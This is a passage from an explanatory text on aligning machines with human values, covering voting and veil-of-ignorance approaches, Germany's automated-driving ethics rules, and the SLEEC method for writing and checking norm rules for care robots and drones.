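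Townsend and colleagues still favour discussion. It shows people exactly where they disagree, and taking part gives them a reason to respect the result even if they lose. They also accept that people may have to live with some deep moral conflicts. Gabriel would call a consensus real only if it included many cultures, gave concrete guidance and kept its support after people had seen it in practice. Unlike a bare commitment to "fairness", the bathroom principle could pass that test in most homes, although it would need a further rule for residents who can't answer.

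### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

Rawls also proposed a thought experiment to find principles that people would agree on if nobody could use their power to get a better deal. People choose the principles from behind a "veil of ignorance". They don't know their own moral beliefs or what position they will have in society, so they can't favour themselves.

Gabriel suggests that people choosing rules for AI behind a veil of ignorance would probably want it to be safe, and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. He is less certain that they would insist on human control. They might also want the technology to help the worst-off most. A strong version of this principle would require AI to benefit the world's poorest people before it could be called aligned with human values.

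A choice between two braking policies shows what the veil of ignorance can and cannot settle. Suppose 80% of a city's people usually ride in driverless cars and 20% usually walk or cycle. If the cars brake gently, the yearly risk of death is 1 in 100,000 for riders and 4 in 100,000 for pedestrians and cyclists. If the cars brake earlier and harder, more of them are hit from behind, so the riders' risk rises to 2 in 100,000, while the risk for pedestrians and cyclists falls to 2.5 in 100,000. Riders voting in their own interest would choose gentle braking and easily outvote everyone else.

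Behind the veil, nobody knows whether she is a rider or a walker. Someone who wants the lowest average risk still chooses gentle braking, because its average is 1.6 in 100,000, compared with 2.1 for hard braking. The economist John Harsanyi thought people behind the veil would reason roughly this way. Rawls thought they would guard against ending up in the worst position, which favours hard braking because nobody then faces a risk above 2.5 in 100,000. People who have set self-interest aside behind the veil can therefore still disagree about risk.

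The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised a different objection, that a hypothetical agreement binds nobody. A cyclist has not consented to a rule just because an imaginary version of her would have. This is right, but the veil can still serve as a test for bias, which does not require anyone's consent. A taxi company that prefers gentle braking should be able to defend that policy to someone who may turn out to be a cyclist. If its only argument is that its customers like smooth rides, the policy fails the test.

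### When people doubt their own principles

So far we have assumed that each person is sure of her own moral view, but many people are not. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) lists this moral uncertainty among the problems that arise once alignment becomes a social question. One response is to give each moral theory a probability of being correct, score every option by each theory, and choose the option with the highest probability-weighted score.

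In the case of the woman who has fallen in her bathroom and refuses help, a designer thinks there is a 60% chance that respect for her choice should decide the matter and a 40% chance that her welfare should. The scores below are invented.

| Option | Respect for choice (60%) | Welfare (40%) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for help at once | 0 | 10 | 4.0 |
| Ask again in ten minutes | 8 | 7 | 7.6 |
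| Leave her alone all night | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |

The method selects asking again, even though that option ranks first under neither theory. It tends to favour options that are not terrible under any plausible theory, which is attractive in a machine that will repeat the same choice in thousands of homes.

However, the method assumes that 10 points of welfare matter as much as 10 points of respect, and no common scale exists for checking this. If every welfare point counted ten times as much, calling at once would score 40 and asking again 32.8. Gabriel has another objection, that people who use the method will assign different probabilities and will still have to persuade one another. For a nurse who gave welfare a 90% probability, calling at once would score 9 and asking again 7.1, so the nurse and the designer would argue about probabilities instead of theories.

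This objection seems serious when the method is used to settle disputes between people, but weaker when someone uses it to make up their own mind. A commission member torn between two views could use it to decide how to vote. The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed getting around the lack of a common scale by treating the theories as voters, each with a weight equal to its probability. That makes moral uncertainty a voting problem too, so the difficulties of voting also apply to it.

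### A vote that runs in a circle

Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Gabriel describes two ways to apply it to AI. Machines could continually collect and add up what people want, or people could discuss principles and then vote on them. He sees more promise in voting, because people who have voted for a principle have endorsed it, which gives it a legitimacy that a philosopher's argument can't provide.

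Suppose 100 residents of a town vote on what a care robot should put first when its duties conflict: obeying the law, reducing harm or following the user's wishes.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Law | Harm reduction | Wishes |
| 35 | Harm reduction | Wishes | Law |
| 25 | Wishes | Law | Harm reduction |

If the town compares two options at a time, law beats harm reduction by 65 to 35, harm reduction beats wishes by 75 to 25, and wishes beat law by 60 to 40. The majority preferences form a cycle, even though each resident's ranking is consistent. The French mathematician Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century.

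The circle lets whoever sets the order of voting choose the winner without changing any votes. If the chair puts law against harm reduction first, law wins and then loses to wishes. If she starts with harm reduction against wishes, harm reduction wins and then loses to law. If she starts with wishes against law, wishes win and then lose to harm reduction.

The town could avoid the circle by giving 2 points for each first-place ranking, 1 for each second and 0 for each third. This is the Borda count, named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda. Harm reduction then wins with 110 points, against 105 for law and 85 for wishes. But 65 of the 100 residents prefer law to harm reduction, so law would win if the town dropped the last-placed option, wishes, from the ballot.

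Adding a near-copy of an option can also change the result, even if nobody changes her mind. Suppose someone splits "law" into "national law" and "national and local law", and every resident ranks the two next to each other with national law ahead. If the four options score 3, 2, 1 and 0 points in order of rank, national law wins with 205 points, while harm reduction and wishes get 145 each.

In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this kind of trouble isn't peculiar to these two methods. Someone looking for a fair way to turn individual rankings into a group ranking might ask for four things:

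- The method should give a complete and consistent ranking whatever rankings people submit.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking should too.
- The group's order of two options should depend only on how people order those two.
- No single person's ranking should always decide the result.

Arrow showed that when there are three or more options, no method can meet all four conditions. Majority voting between pairs fails the first because it can rank the options in a circle. The Borda count fails the third because its ranking of law and harm reduction depended on whether wishes were on the ballot. A town should therefore stop looking for a perfect method, decide which condition it can most easily give up, and announce its method before anyone votes.

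The theorem applies to voting methods that must handle every possible set of rankings, but real opinions are often more orderly. Suppose the town votes on a speed limit for delivery robots, and 30 people favour 4 kilometres an hour, 45 favour 5 and 25 favour 6. If everyone likes a limit less the further it is from their favourite, 5 beats 4 by 70 to 30 and beats 6 by 75 to 25, and majority preferences cannot form a circle. Votes on a single number are therefore safer than votes on the order of broad principles. Gabriel, following the economist Amartya Sen, treats designing voting procedures as a craft in which people do the best they can without expecting a perfect system.

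### Letting a million voters steer a car

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a system that would let a driverless car decide ethical dilemmas by such a vote. They used 18,254,285 answers from 1,303,778 people on the Moral Machine website. From these, they estimated how much weight each person gave to 23 features, such as the number of victims, their type and whether they were crossing legally, so that the system could predict that person's choices in new dilemmas. Then they averaged everyone's weights. The car would use these averages to score each possible outcome and choose the one with the highest score, but only if it had no way to avoid a crash and the law did not determine what it should do.

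Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, with the kind of statistical model they used, all the common voting rules would accept the same winner. This is consistent with Arrow's theorem because the averaging replaces a million voters with one average voter, and one voter's scores can't form a cycle. In the town's vote, the average scores are 1.1 for harm reduction, 1.05 for law and 0.85 for wishes, but this ranking doesn't show that 65 people prefer law to harm reduction.

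In 3,000 test dilemmas, the average model made the same choice as a Borda count over the separate voters' models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. Averaging therefore loses little compared with a Borda count, but the test didn't measure whether the choices were right. The individual models were also rough, since each person had answered only about 14 dilemmas. In a simulation with artificial voters, even 30 answers each gave the correct winner only 84.3% of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues expected much of this error to cancel out. They admitted that features such as sex and profession perhaps shouldn't count at all.

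Some of the same researchers later used the method at a food charity in Pittsburgh to help decide which organisations should receive donations. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Many answered up to 100 questions, and their models predicted their choices about 90% of the time. This seems a better use of the method, because the voters understood the decisions and would be affected by the results.

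Averaging can also be unfair to minorities. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied a simple population of two groups whose members all share their group's weights. With two features, each group's weights can be drawn as an arrow, and the wider the angle between the arrows, the more the groups disagree. At 90 degrees they disagree on half of all dilemmas, and at 150 degrees on five in six.

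In this model, a minority of 30% gets its way in about 26% of the disputed cases when the arrows are at 90 degrees, and in only about 13% at 150 degrees. Its influence is therefore less than proportional to its size, and is smallest when it disagrees most, even if everyone answers honestly.

If people answer strategically, the minority does worse still. Members of the majority can exaggerate their weights until the average exactly matches their true preferences, whatever the minority reports. Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority wins every dispute whenever there is a stable outcome, meaning one where neither group could gain by changing its answers. No stable outcome exists if the groups are almost equal in size and almost completely opposed. People can answer strategically without coordinating, as long as each knows roughly what the average will be.

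Real groups are never so uniform, and visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to exaggerate because no car was going to use their answers. The result about strategic voting is therefore a warning about official votes and doesn't show a fault in the existing data. The result about honest voters is more troubling for the existing system because it doesn't depend on anyone exaggerating.

Other methods have their own drawbacks. The town could take the median weight on each feature instead of the average, which removes any one person's incentive to lie. But in the two-group model the median always belongs to the majority, so the minority never wins. Or the town could draw one resident at random and use her weights. A 30% minority would then have a 30% chance of setting the weights, and nobody would gain by lying. But a single draw for a whole fleet would make every cyclist's safety depend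 on luck, and a new draw for each crash would make identical cars behave differently at the same crossing. Feffer and colleagues conclude that no formula will reconcile conflicting values by itself, and that people also need ways to debate them.

Companies that train robots on people's preferences may be holding such votes without realising it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) examines the usual way of training language models, in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Under ideal conditions, this ranks the answers exactly as a Borda count would. It therefore favours answers that nearly everyone finds acceptable over those that some people love and others hate, and adding near-copies of an answer can change the ranking. Many developers first reduce each comparison to the majority's choice,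 which creates a different voting rule that counts how many one-to-one contests each answer wins. In the town's vote, this rule would produce a three-way tie, since each option wins one contest. A robot maker that uses either method has chosen whose preferences count and should be able to explain that choice.

### Germany's ethics commission

The report of the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) is a rare case in which people with very different outlooks agreed on rules for machines and a parliament then turned some of those rules into law. Germany's transport minister appointed the commission, which first met in September 2016 and was chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. The other 13 members included law professors, a philosopher, a professor of business ethics, a Catholic bishop, managers from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the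 heads of a motoring club and a consumer federation. None of the posts listed represents cyclists, pedestrians or disabled people, and only one member was a woman.

The members held five full meetings, heard outside experts and rode in experimental cars. In June 2017 they published 20 rules. Under rule 7, a car must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. Rule 8 states that nobody can program a choice between one human life and another in a way that is ethically beyond question. Rule 9 covers accidents that a car can't avoid and has four parts:

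- A car must not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition.
- Nobody may offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
- People who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't.

The second and third parts are hard to reconcile. Suppose a car will hit five people in the road unless it swerves and hits one on the pavement. Swerving reduces the number of victims, but it also seems to offset one life against five. The Constitutional Court had earlier rejected shooting down a hijacked plane to save people on the ground, because this would use the innocent passengers as mere instruments.

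In *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview published by the Technical University of Munich, the commission member Christoph Lütge explained why he thought cars differed from the plane case. The people in the plane are real individuals whom the state would choose to kill, whereas a programmer who reduces casualties in general doesn't know who the victims will be. This resembles a choice behind the veil of ignorance, since every road user gains from the lower risk before anyone knows who will be in danger. Lütge added that the number of people hurt isn't all that matters, and that a car shouldn't kill one person to avoid grazing several. He also thought programmers couldn't decide to sacrifice the driver. If a child appears on a cliff road, the car should brake as hard as it can and stay on the road.

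The members could not agree on one explanation of rule 9, as they acknowledge in their report. They reject sacrificing one person to save several, but allow that reducing the number of victims may be acceptable if all of them are already in danger. They had something like an overlapping consensus, in which they accepted the same text for different reasons. Those reasons lead to different answers in the case of the five people in the road, which is the problem Townsend and colleagues describe. The report also leaves open who counts as uninvolved. A person on the pavement probably does, but a cyclist in the next lane may not.

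*Clarity for the Automated Vehicle Ethics Debate*, a summary of the report by the American transport think tank Eno, concludes that programming an answer to such dilemmas would be futile and that developers should concentrate on avoiding crashes. This fits rule 8 but does not address the third part of rule 9. It also leaves a practical problem, because a car with no instructions for a dilemma still does something, usually braking in its lane, and that also determines who gets hit.

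In August 2017 the government adopted an action plan to put the rules into effect, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. The autonomous driving law followed in July 2021. It requires a system that avoids and reduces harm, gives human life the highest priority, and does not weigh people by personal characteristics when it cannot avoid endangering someone's life. Parliament left out the ban on offsetting victims, but it also did not require cars to save the larger number of people, which most people in surveys want. Manufacturers must therefore decide what their cars do when the choice is between five people and one.

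The following year, the government also settled whether a car may put its occupants first, as a Mercedes representative had suggested the company's cars would. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), an ordinance that fills in the details of the 2021 law, requires that a car not rank the lives of people outside it below those of its occupants. EU technical rules of August 2022 contain almost the same provision, along with the ban on weighing personal characteristics, so part of a German committee's text became a rule for the EU market within about five years.

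Few cars have had to follow it yet. According to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a briefing by the German parliament's research service, neither cars that drive themselves under certain conditions nor fully driverless ones had reached German roads in significant numbers by May 2026. Mercedes and BMW had announced that they would stop offering their conditional systems, citing high costs and weak demand. Nobody knows yet whether the German public will still support the rules after a fatal crash. Gabriel considers this an important test of a consensus.

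### Who should choose

A government could ask an expert commission to choose the principles, but it could also convene a citizens' panel, whose members are drawn by lot and hear evidence before they vote, or leave the choice to a standards committee of engineers and company representatives.

| Body | Legitimacy | Skill | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert commission | Limited, because a minister picks the members | Strong in law, ethics and engineering | Months for a report, years for a law |
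| Citizens' panel | Higher, because anyone might be picked | Depends on the evidence members hear | Several weekends, plus preparation |
| Standards committee | Low on moral questions, because companies often dominate | Strongest on technical detail | Usually years |

The German commission took about nine months to report, and parliament took four more years to pass the law. Standards committees are often slower than people expect. The safety standard for service robots, ISO 13482, was published in 2014, and its next edition came out in 2025. Governments can hurry a committee, as China is doing with its humanoid standard, but a hurried committee relies even more on the manufacturers that already have the knowledge.

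Citizens' panels have already considered harder moral questions than braking. Between late 2016 and spring 2017, Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, made up of 99 randomly chosen people and a judge, spent five weekends on abortion. Its recommendation led to a referendum, which gave the whole electorate the final vote. A panel on robots would need good briefings, and whoever wrote them could steer the result, much as the chair steered the town's vote. Random selection can also leave out small groups. If 2% of people use wheelchairs, a panel of 100 chosen purely by lot has about a 13% chance of including none of them. Organisers can reserve seats to prevent this, but they must then decide which groups deserve them.

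*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), an expert report for the European Commission, called for public involvement instead of prescribing answers to crash dilemmas. This is sensible, because experts in braking distances or constitutional law have no special right to decide who should bear a risk. But the public can't help choose every setting of every machine. Gabriel discusses a proposal to require stronger endorsement for a system's fundamental goals than for its low-level rules, and the three bodies could divide their work on the same principle.

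Germany left open whether a car may swerve to save five people if doing so would kill one. An expert commission could list the possible rules and remove any that violate human rights. A citizens' panel could then hear from engineers, cyclists and the families of crash victims, and recommend one of the remaining rules. Parliament should vote on it, because the rule affects who may die and voters can remove a parliament that gets it wrong. If parliament decided that a car may swerve to save the larger number, a standards committee would still have to specify how certain the car must be that it has detected five people and has not mistaken shadows for people.

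## Turning principles into rules a machine can apply

Engineers cannot directly program a principle such as respect for a person's choices, because no sensor detects disrespect. They have to restate it in terms of things a robot can detect, such as someone saying no, a smoke alarm sounding or four minutes passing.

Researchers at the University of York and in Canada have developed a detailed method for turning social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms into precise rules for a machine, called SLEEC rules. Townsend and colleagues set out the original version in 2022, using the example of a robot that helps people dress. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026), Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues extended it to the whole development of a machine, in five stages: listing what the machine can do, writing the rules, checking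 them for faults, building them in, and verifying that the design follows them. According to *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), the rules govern how a machine responds to particular circumstances, not its overall goals.

### From a principle to a rule

The engineers first tell the rest of the group what the robot can sense and do. The dressing robot has cameras that estimate the user's posture, a smartwatch that detects falls, speech recognition, and a link to the house that opens and closes the curtains. Some capabilities create ethical problems. For example, a camera-based motion sensor threatens privacy more than an infrared one. A robot can also lack capabilities it ethically needs. For instance, one that detects illness but cannot contact anyone fails in its duty of care. Calinescu and colleagues think makers who cannot find a workable combination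 of capabilities and rules should cancel the robot, and they count cancellation as a good outcome.

The group then chooses the principles that matter for this robot, drawing on laws, professional codes, religious teaching and moral philosophy. Townsend and colleagues do not rank the principles in advance, because they think a principle's importance depends on the setting.

Each principle needs a stand-in that the robot can observe, which Townsend and colleagues call a proxy. Spoken consent can be a proxy for autonomy, and the robot can detect it with speech recognition. Keeping the curtains closed while someone is undressed can be a proxy for one part of privacy. Townsend and colleagues accept that a proxy covers much less than its principle.

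With these in place, the group can write a first rule that the robot opens the curtains when the user asks. Lawyers, carers, users and others then look for ways in which obeying the rule could do harm. The user may be undressed, so they add a defeater, which is a stated circumstance in which the rule does not apply or another response replaces it. In this case, the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why. But a refusal could badly upset someone, so they add another defeater that makes the robot open the curtains after all if the user is highly distressed. The group repeats this process with each new version until another round would no longer improve the rule.

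The finished rule is precise, but people can still dispute it. If a naked, confused man shouts at the closed curtains, the robot would open them and expose him to the street. Many families would want it to offer him a dressing gown first. With this method, they can at least see which line of the rule to change.

### When, then, within, unless

In *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) describe the language they use to write rules. "When" introduces the event that triggers a rule, and "then" introduces the response. "Within" sets a time limit, "otherwise" gives a fallback if the deadline is missed, and "unless" introduces an exception, called a defeater. The language separates events, which happen at a moment, from measures, such as the temperature or whether anyone is nearby,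 which the robot can look up at any time.

One of their rules requires a firefighting drone to sound an alarm when its camera starts, unless a person is nearby. In that case it must fly home, because a loud alarm beside a firefighter would be antisocial. A final exception removes both duties above 35°C, since that much heat suggests a fire. With a person nearby, then, the drone must go home at 20°C but may stay and film at 40°C. The lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists who helped design the language strongly preferred "unless" to the programmer's "if, then, else", mainly because it made rules with several exceptions easier to read.

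The rule language is stricter than everyday speech. Suppose a rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request unless the user is undressed. The "unless" clause, or defeater, removes the duty to open the curtains but doesn't forbid the robot to open them. Anyone who wants a ban must write it explicitly, with a time limit so that it doesn't disable the action permanently.

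### A fall and a smoke alarm

Calinescu and colleagues apply the method to a robot from a project called ALMI, which helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook pasta and calls for help in an emergency. The project chose these tasks with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. Two of the robot's rules concern emergency calls:

- When a smoke alarm sounds, the robot must call emergency support within 2 minutes.
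- When someone is on the floor, it must call within 4 minutes, unless the person does not agree, in which case it must not call for 4 minutes.

Each rule seems reasonable alone, but they can conflict. Suppose the user falls at 12:00 and refuses help, so the robot may not call until after 12:04. If a smoke alarm sounds at 12:01, the robot has to call by 12:03, while the ban is still in force, so it must break one of the rules. The paper's commentary gives the ban as three minutes, but the table below uses the four minutes in the printed rule. The last column shows the repair that Calinescu and colleagues suggest, which cuts the ban to one minute.

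| Smoke alarm sounds | Call due by | Can the robot obey both rules with a 4-minute ban? | With a 1-minute ban? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:58:30, and the robot has not called by 12:00 | 12:00:30 | No | No |
| 11:59:30, and the robot has not called by 12:00 | 12:01:30 | No | Yes, by waiting until after 12:01 |
| 12:00:30 | 12:02:30 | No | Yes, by waiting until after 12:01 |
| 12:02 | 12:04 | No | Yes, at once |
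| 12:03 | 12:05 | Yes, by waiting until after 12:04 | Yes, at once |

The robot cannot obey both of the original rules if the alarm sounds within two minutes after the fall. An alarm at 12:03 causes no strict conflict, but the robot has to stand by for a minute while the fire grows.

The one-minute ban removes every conflict in which the alarm follows the fall. A conflict remains if the alarm sounds between one and two minutes before the fall and the robot has not yet called, perhaps because it was finishing another job. The change also has a drawback for people who never have a fire, because after 12:01 no rule stops the robot from calling, even if the user is still saying no.

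Adding an exception for smoke to the four-minute ban would work only if the alarm was already sounding at 12:00, because in this language the robot checks a rule's conditions at the moment of the trigger. An alarm at 12:01 would not lift the ban. A better repair might be a one-minute ban that the robot renews while the user keeps refusing and no alarm is sounding. The robot would then have to wait at most a minute after an alarm, and if no alarm sounded, her refusal would last as long as she wanted.

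Calinescu and colleagues simply give the smoke alarm priority in their description of the robot's software. Most people would agree with that, but the priority does not appear in the written rules, where a lawyer or a user could question it. Some duties will still conflict however the rules are written, so the robot needs a way to act when they do.

### Checking the rules and the design

A person can find this conflict with a pencil, but a set of 30 rules is harder. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, built a tool that translates the rules into logic and searches for sequences of events that expose a fault. To find a conflict, it looks for a situation, such as a refusal followed by a smoke alarm, after which no course of action would obey every rule. It also looks for other faults:

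- **Redundancy.** A rule adds nothing to the others. Suppose one rule makes the robot signal as soon as a dressed user asks for the curtains to be opened, and another makes it open them within 20 minutes of the signal. A further rule that it must open them within 30 minutes of the request is then redundant. If the 20 minutes became 40, the rule would matter again.
- **Excessive restriction.** The rules prevent something the robot should do. In one example, the robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of calling. It is therefore gone after 25 minutes at most, although its designers wanted it to stay for at least 30.
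- **Insufficiency.** The robot can obey every rule and still do something wrong. If one rule makes it open the curtains after calling support and no rule forbids opening them on an undressed person, it may expose her to the street.

Redundant rules can cause trouble if someone later changes one and forgets to change its near-copy. Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, recommend fixing conflicts first and redundancies last, because a conflict can make a useful rule look redundant.

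Feng, Townsend and colleagues tried the tool on 233 rules for nine systems, including care robots, a drone that treats diseased trees, and driverless cars that give way to emergency vehicles. It found 20 conflicts, 8 redundancies, 2 cases of excessive restriction and 38 of insufficiency that the rule writers accepted as real. It took less than a minute per system on a laptop. The teams had already reviewed their rules by hand and missed these faults. Each conflict arose only under particular conditions, which helps to explain why they missed it.

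The tool reports an insufficiency only if someone has first described the bad outcome, so it cannot find a danger nobody has thought of. It also treats the terms in the rules as unrelated symbols. If one rule mutes a robot's notifications when the battery is low and another sends the user a warning, the tool reports no problem, though a muted robot can't warn anyone. Feng, Marsso and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 to suggest which terms contradict each other, and it identified this contradiction. Because such models make mistakes, a logic program and then the stakeholders filter GPT-4's suggestions.

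Lawyers and carers also have to understand what the tool reports. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) shortened the reports by leaving out irrelevant details. A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer resolved faults faster with the new version than with the old one, but four people are too few to show how much faster others would be. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) uses a language model to explain each inconsistency in everyday words.

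Once the rules are consistent, engineers connect each term to a sensor reading or an action. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) shows how to translate the rules into classical logic, so that software can work out a robot's duties from what the robot observes. Other software can test a model of the robot's design against the rules. In the ALMI example, the engineers had let the robot finish its current task before dealing with an emergency. The software found a sequence in which the user fell while the robot was fetching ingredients, and the robot took five minutes to call for help, when the rule allows four. Because the test covers only a model of the design, it will not reveal problems with the real robot, such as a camera that misses falls behind the sofa.

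### IEEE 7000 and rules that hold by degree

IEEE 7000, published by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers in 2021, starts at an earlier stage. A company that follows it describes how people will use a product and whom it will affect, then asks those people what they value. The company also considers the product's likely consequences, the character traits it might encourage and the duties people have. It then ranks the resulting values, turns them into requirements for the product and manages the risk of failing to meet each one.

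Some of those requirements may not concern the robot's decisions. A care company might replace a bathroom camera with a pressure-sensitive mat, or promise that a nurse will ring back within five minutes. The York method can also remove a capability, but because it starts from a list of what the robot can do, a group using it may be more likely to write rules for the camera than to ask whether the bathroom needs one. IEEE 7000, however, would not reveal that an alarm one minute after a fall leaves the robot no time when it is permitted to call. A company could sensibly use IEEE 7000 to decide what kind of robot to build, and SLEEC rules for the decisions it leaves to the robot.

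Another weakness of the curtain rule is that it depends on whether someone is "undressed" or "highly distressed", and both come in degrees. Fuzzy rules address this by allowing a statement to be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. In an example from *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026), the user scores her own clothes, giving a top 0.4, trousers or a skirt 0.5 and a nightgown 0.8. She counts as dressed when the total reaches 0.8, so a T-shirt with trousers is enough, at 0.9, but a T-shirt alone is not.

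To estimate distress, the robot combines the user's age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature. A table of rules assigns each combination a low, medium or high level of distress, with typical values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Readings usually match several rules partly, so the robot averages the values of those rules, giving more weight to closer matches. In the worked example, the result is 0.635, which is above the threshold of 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains for an undressed user.

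If the rules for medium distress carried 55% of the weight and those for high distress carried 45%, the score would be 0.635. With a threshold of 0.65, halfway between the two typical values, the curtains would stay closed. The fuzzy method therefore replaces an argument about the word "highly" with one about a number, and the robot still either opens the curtains or doesn't. The number has the advantage of being easier to test and adjust than the word. But a fever also raises heart rate and temperature, and a person who feels quietly humiliated may show no change in either. Assadi and Inverardi worked through an example but did not test the method on people. The York language can already express some gradations with ordered scales such as light, moderate and strong.

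### Stand-ins, absent people and surprises

The ALMI fall rule contains a more dangerous fault than the conflict with the smoke alarm. It forbids the robot to call for help if the person does not agree, and an unconscious person cannot agree. The robot would therefore treat her silence as a refusal and leave her on the floor. Calinescu and colleagues found this fault with the check for excessive restriction, because the rules blocked something the robot was built to do. Their revised rule forbids the call only if the person is responsive, which the robot tests by asking whether she is okay.

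Responsiveness is a better stand-in, but it can still fail. A woman who has hit her head may refuse clearly without understanding her situation, and a deaf man may seem unresponsive when he is fine. The drone's rule has a similar weakness because it uses 35°C as a sign of fire. The air in Seville can be hotter than that on an ordinary summer afternoon, and the rule would then allow the drone to film a bystander without warning her.

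People who would notice such errors are often missing from the meeting. A Muslim user may pray at home five times a day, kneeling and touching her forehead to the floor, and would not normally stop to answer a robot. If the robot's camera system classified her as a person on the floor, the robot would treat her as unresponsive under the revised rule and have to make a call within four minutes. This could cause 35 false alarms a week. The revision protects unconscious users, but it would make the robot intolerable for her, and she could easily have warned the designers.

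Townsend and colleagues want users, carers, advocacy groups and community leaders to help write the rules. But in the study by Feng, Townsend and colleagues, eight co-authors wrote the 233 rules: an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. Their rules are good enough for testing software, but they are weak evidence that the people who live with these machines would accept them. A small group of experts may also produce fewer conflicts simply because nobody in the group holds the opposing view.

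Even a well-chosen group cannot foresee every situation. ALMI has 39 rules with 8 defeaters and can look up 15 measures, which would give 32,768 combinations if each measure had only two possible values. A single defeater covers many combinations, but nobody will examine them all. Under one rule, the dressing robot closes the curtains while the user dresses, except on the third floor or above, presumably because nobody can see in. But a resident who lives opposite another tower block would be visible from there.

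Changes of mind are particularly easy to overlook. Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, studied a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's health. If the patient withdrew consent to full monitoring while the system was tracking him outdoors, one rule required it to stop and another required it to continue, so it got stuck. A checking tool found the conflict before anyone used the system, but Silva Junior and colleagues warn that people often discover what a value implies only after the system is in use. Companies therefore need to record cases that no rule fits and bring them back to the group.

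### Can ethics be written as rules?

Moral particularists, of whom Jonathan Dancy is the best known, would say that better drafting cannot fix these failures. They hold that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another. If the woman on the bathroom floor is laughing, that usually suggests she is all right, which is a reason to leave her alone. But if she has hit her head and nothing funny has happened, her laughter is a reason to call for help. The group could write an exception for head injuries, but that would need its own exception if her grandson was on the phone telling her a joke. A good carer understands the scene without consulting a list, and particularists doubt that any list could replace that understanding.

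Townsend and colleagues concede much of this. They agree with Alan Turing that nobody can write rules for every circumstance, and they think a principle with all its exceptions built in would be too long for anyone to learn or use. Their rules are defaults that hold unless an exception defeats them, and the list of exceptions stays open. In their view, applying a principle "always involves judgement", which people supply when they decide which exceptions matter. They do not take a side in the wider dispute over whether a limited set of principles can capture ethics, as generalists believe and particularists deny.

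This reply defends the rules as a summary of good judgement in familiar situations. But the group judges months in advance, while the carer in the particularist's example judges on the spot. The difference matters little for smoke alarms, where the same few exceptions recur, but much more in a family quarrel, where the same remark can be affectionate from one person and cruel from another.

Particularism also poses a practical problem for engineers. A robot that judged every case afresh might understand the woman's laughter, but nobody could check its judgements beforehand the way software checks the fall and smoke rules. Hospitals face a milder version of this problem, and they give new nurses protocols but let experienced ones depart from them if they can explain why.

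A robot could follow its rules in ordinary cases and ask a person when something unusual happens. The philosopher Richard Holton, who tried to reconcile particularism with principles, suggested that moral reasoning needs a closing clause, "That's it", meaning that nothing else is relevant. A robot can conclude this only about things it can sense. If it cannot detect a head injury, it will hear a woman on the floor laughing, find that no exception applies, and leave her there without asking anyone.

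## Acting when duties conflict

Careful drafting can remove some conflicts between rules. Others remain because both duties are sound and the machine can't fulfil both. A car stuck behind a broken-down van must either cross a solid line or hold up the street. If a user refuses her heart tablets, a care robot can't both respect her refusal and protect her health. Designers have to decide beforehand which duty takes priority, and under what conditions.

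### Breaking a traffic rule for a good reason

The simplest policy for a driverless car is to always obey the law. Ford already had this policy as a company, and Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* describes how it led the engineer Christian Gerdes and colleagues at Ford to ask whether the policy should also apply to automated driving. Applying it leaves decisions about how cars drive to legislators rather than companies.

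But a car that keeps well within the rules can still drive badly. In 2015 police in California stopped a Google car that was doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone, with a queue behind it. Google had capped the car's speed at 25 mph for safety, but Californian law also forbids driving so slowly that other traffic can't move normally.

Strict obedience also requires the car to know which rules apply where it is. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, tested how well a language model could match 310 provisions of Chinese traffic law to the road situations they cover. Their best method found about 95% of the correct matches, but about a quarter of its matches were wrong. A car that relied on it would sometimes obey a rule meant for a different kind of road.

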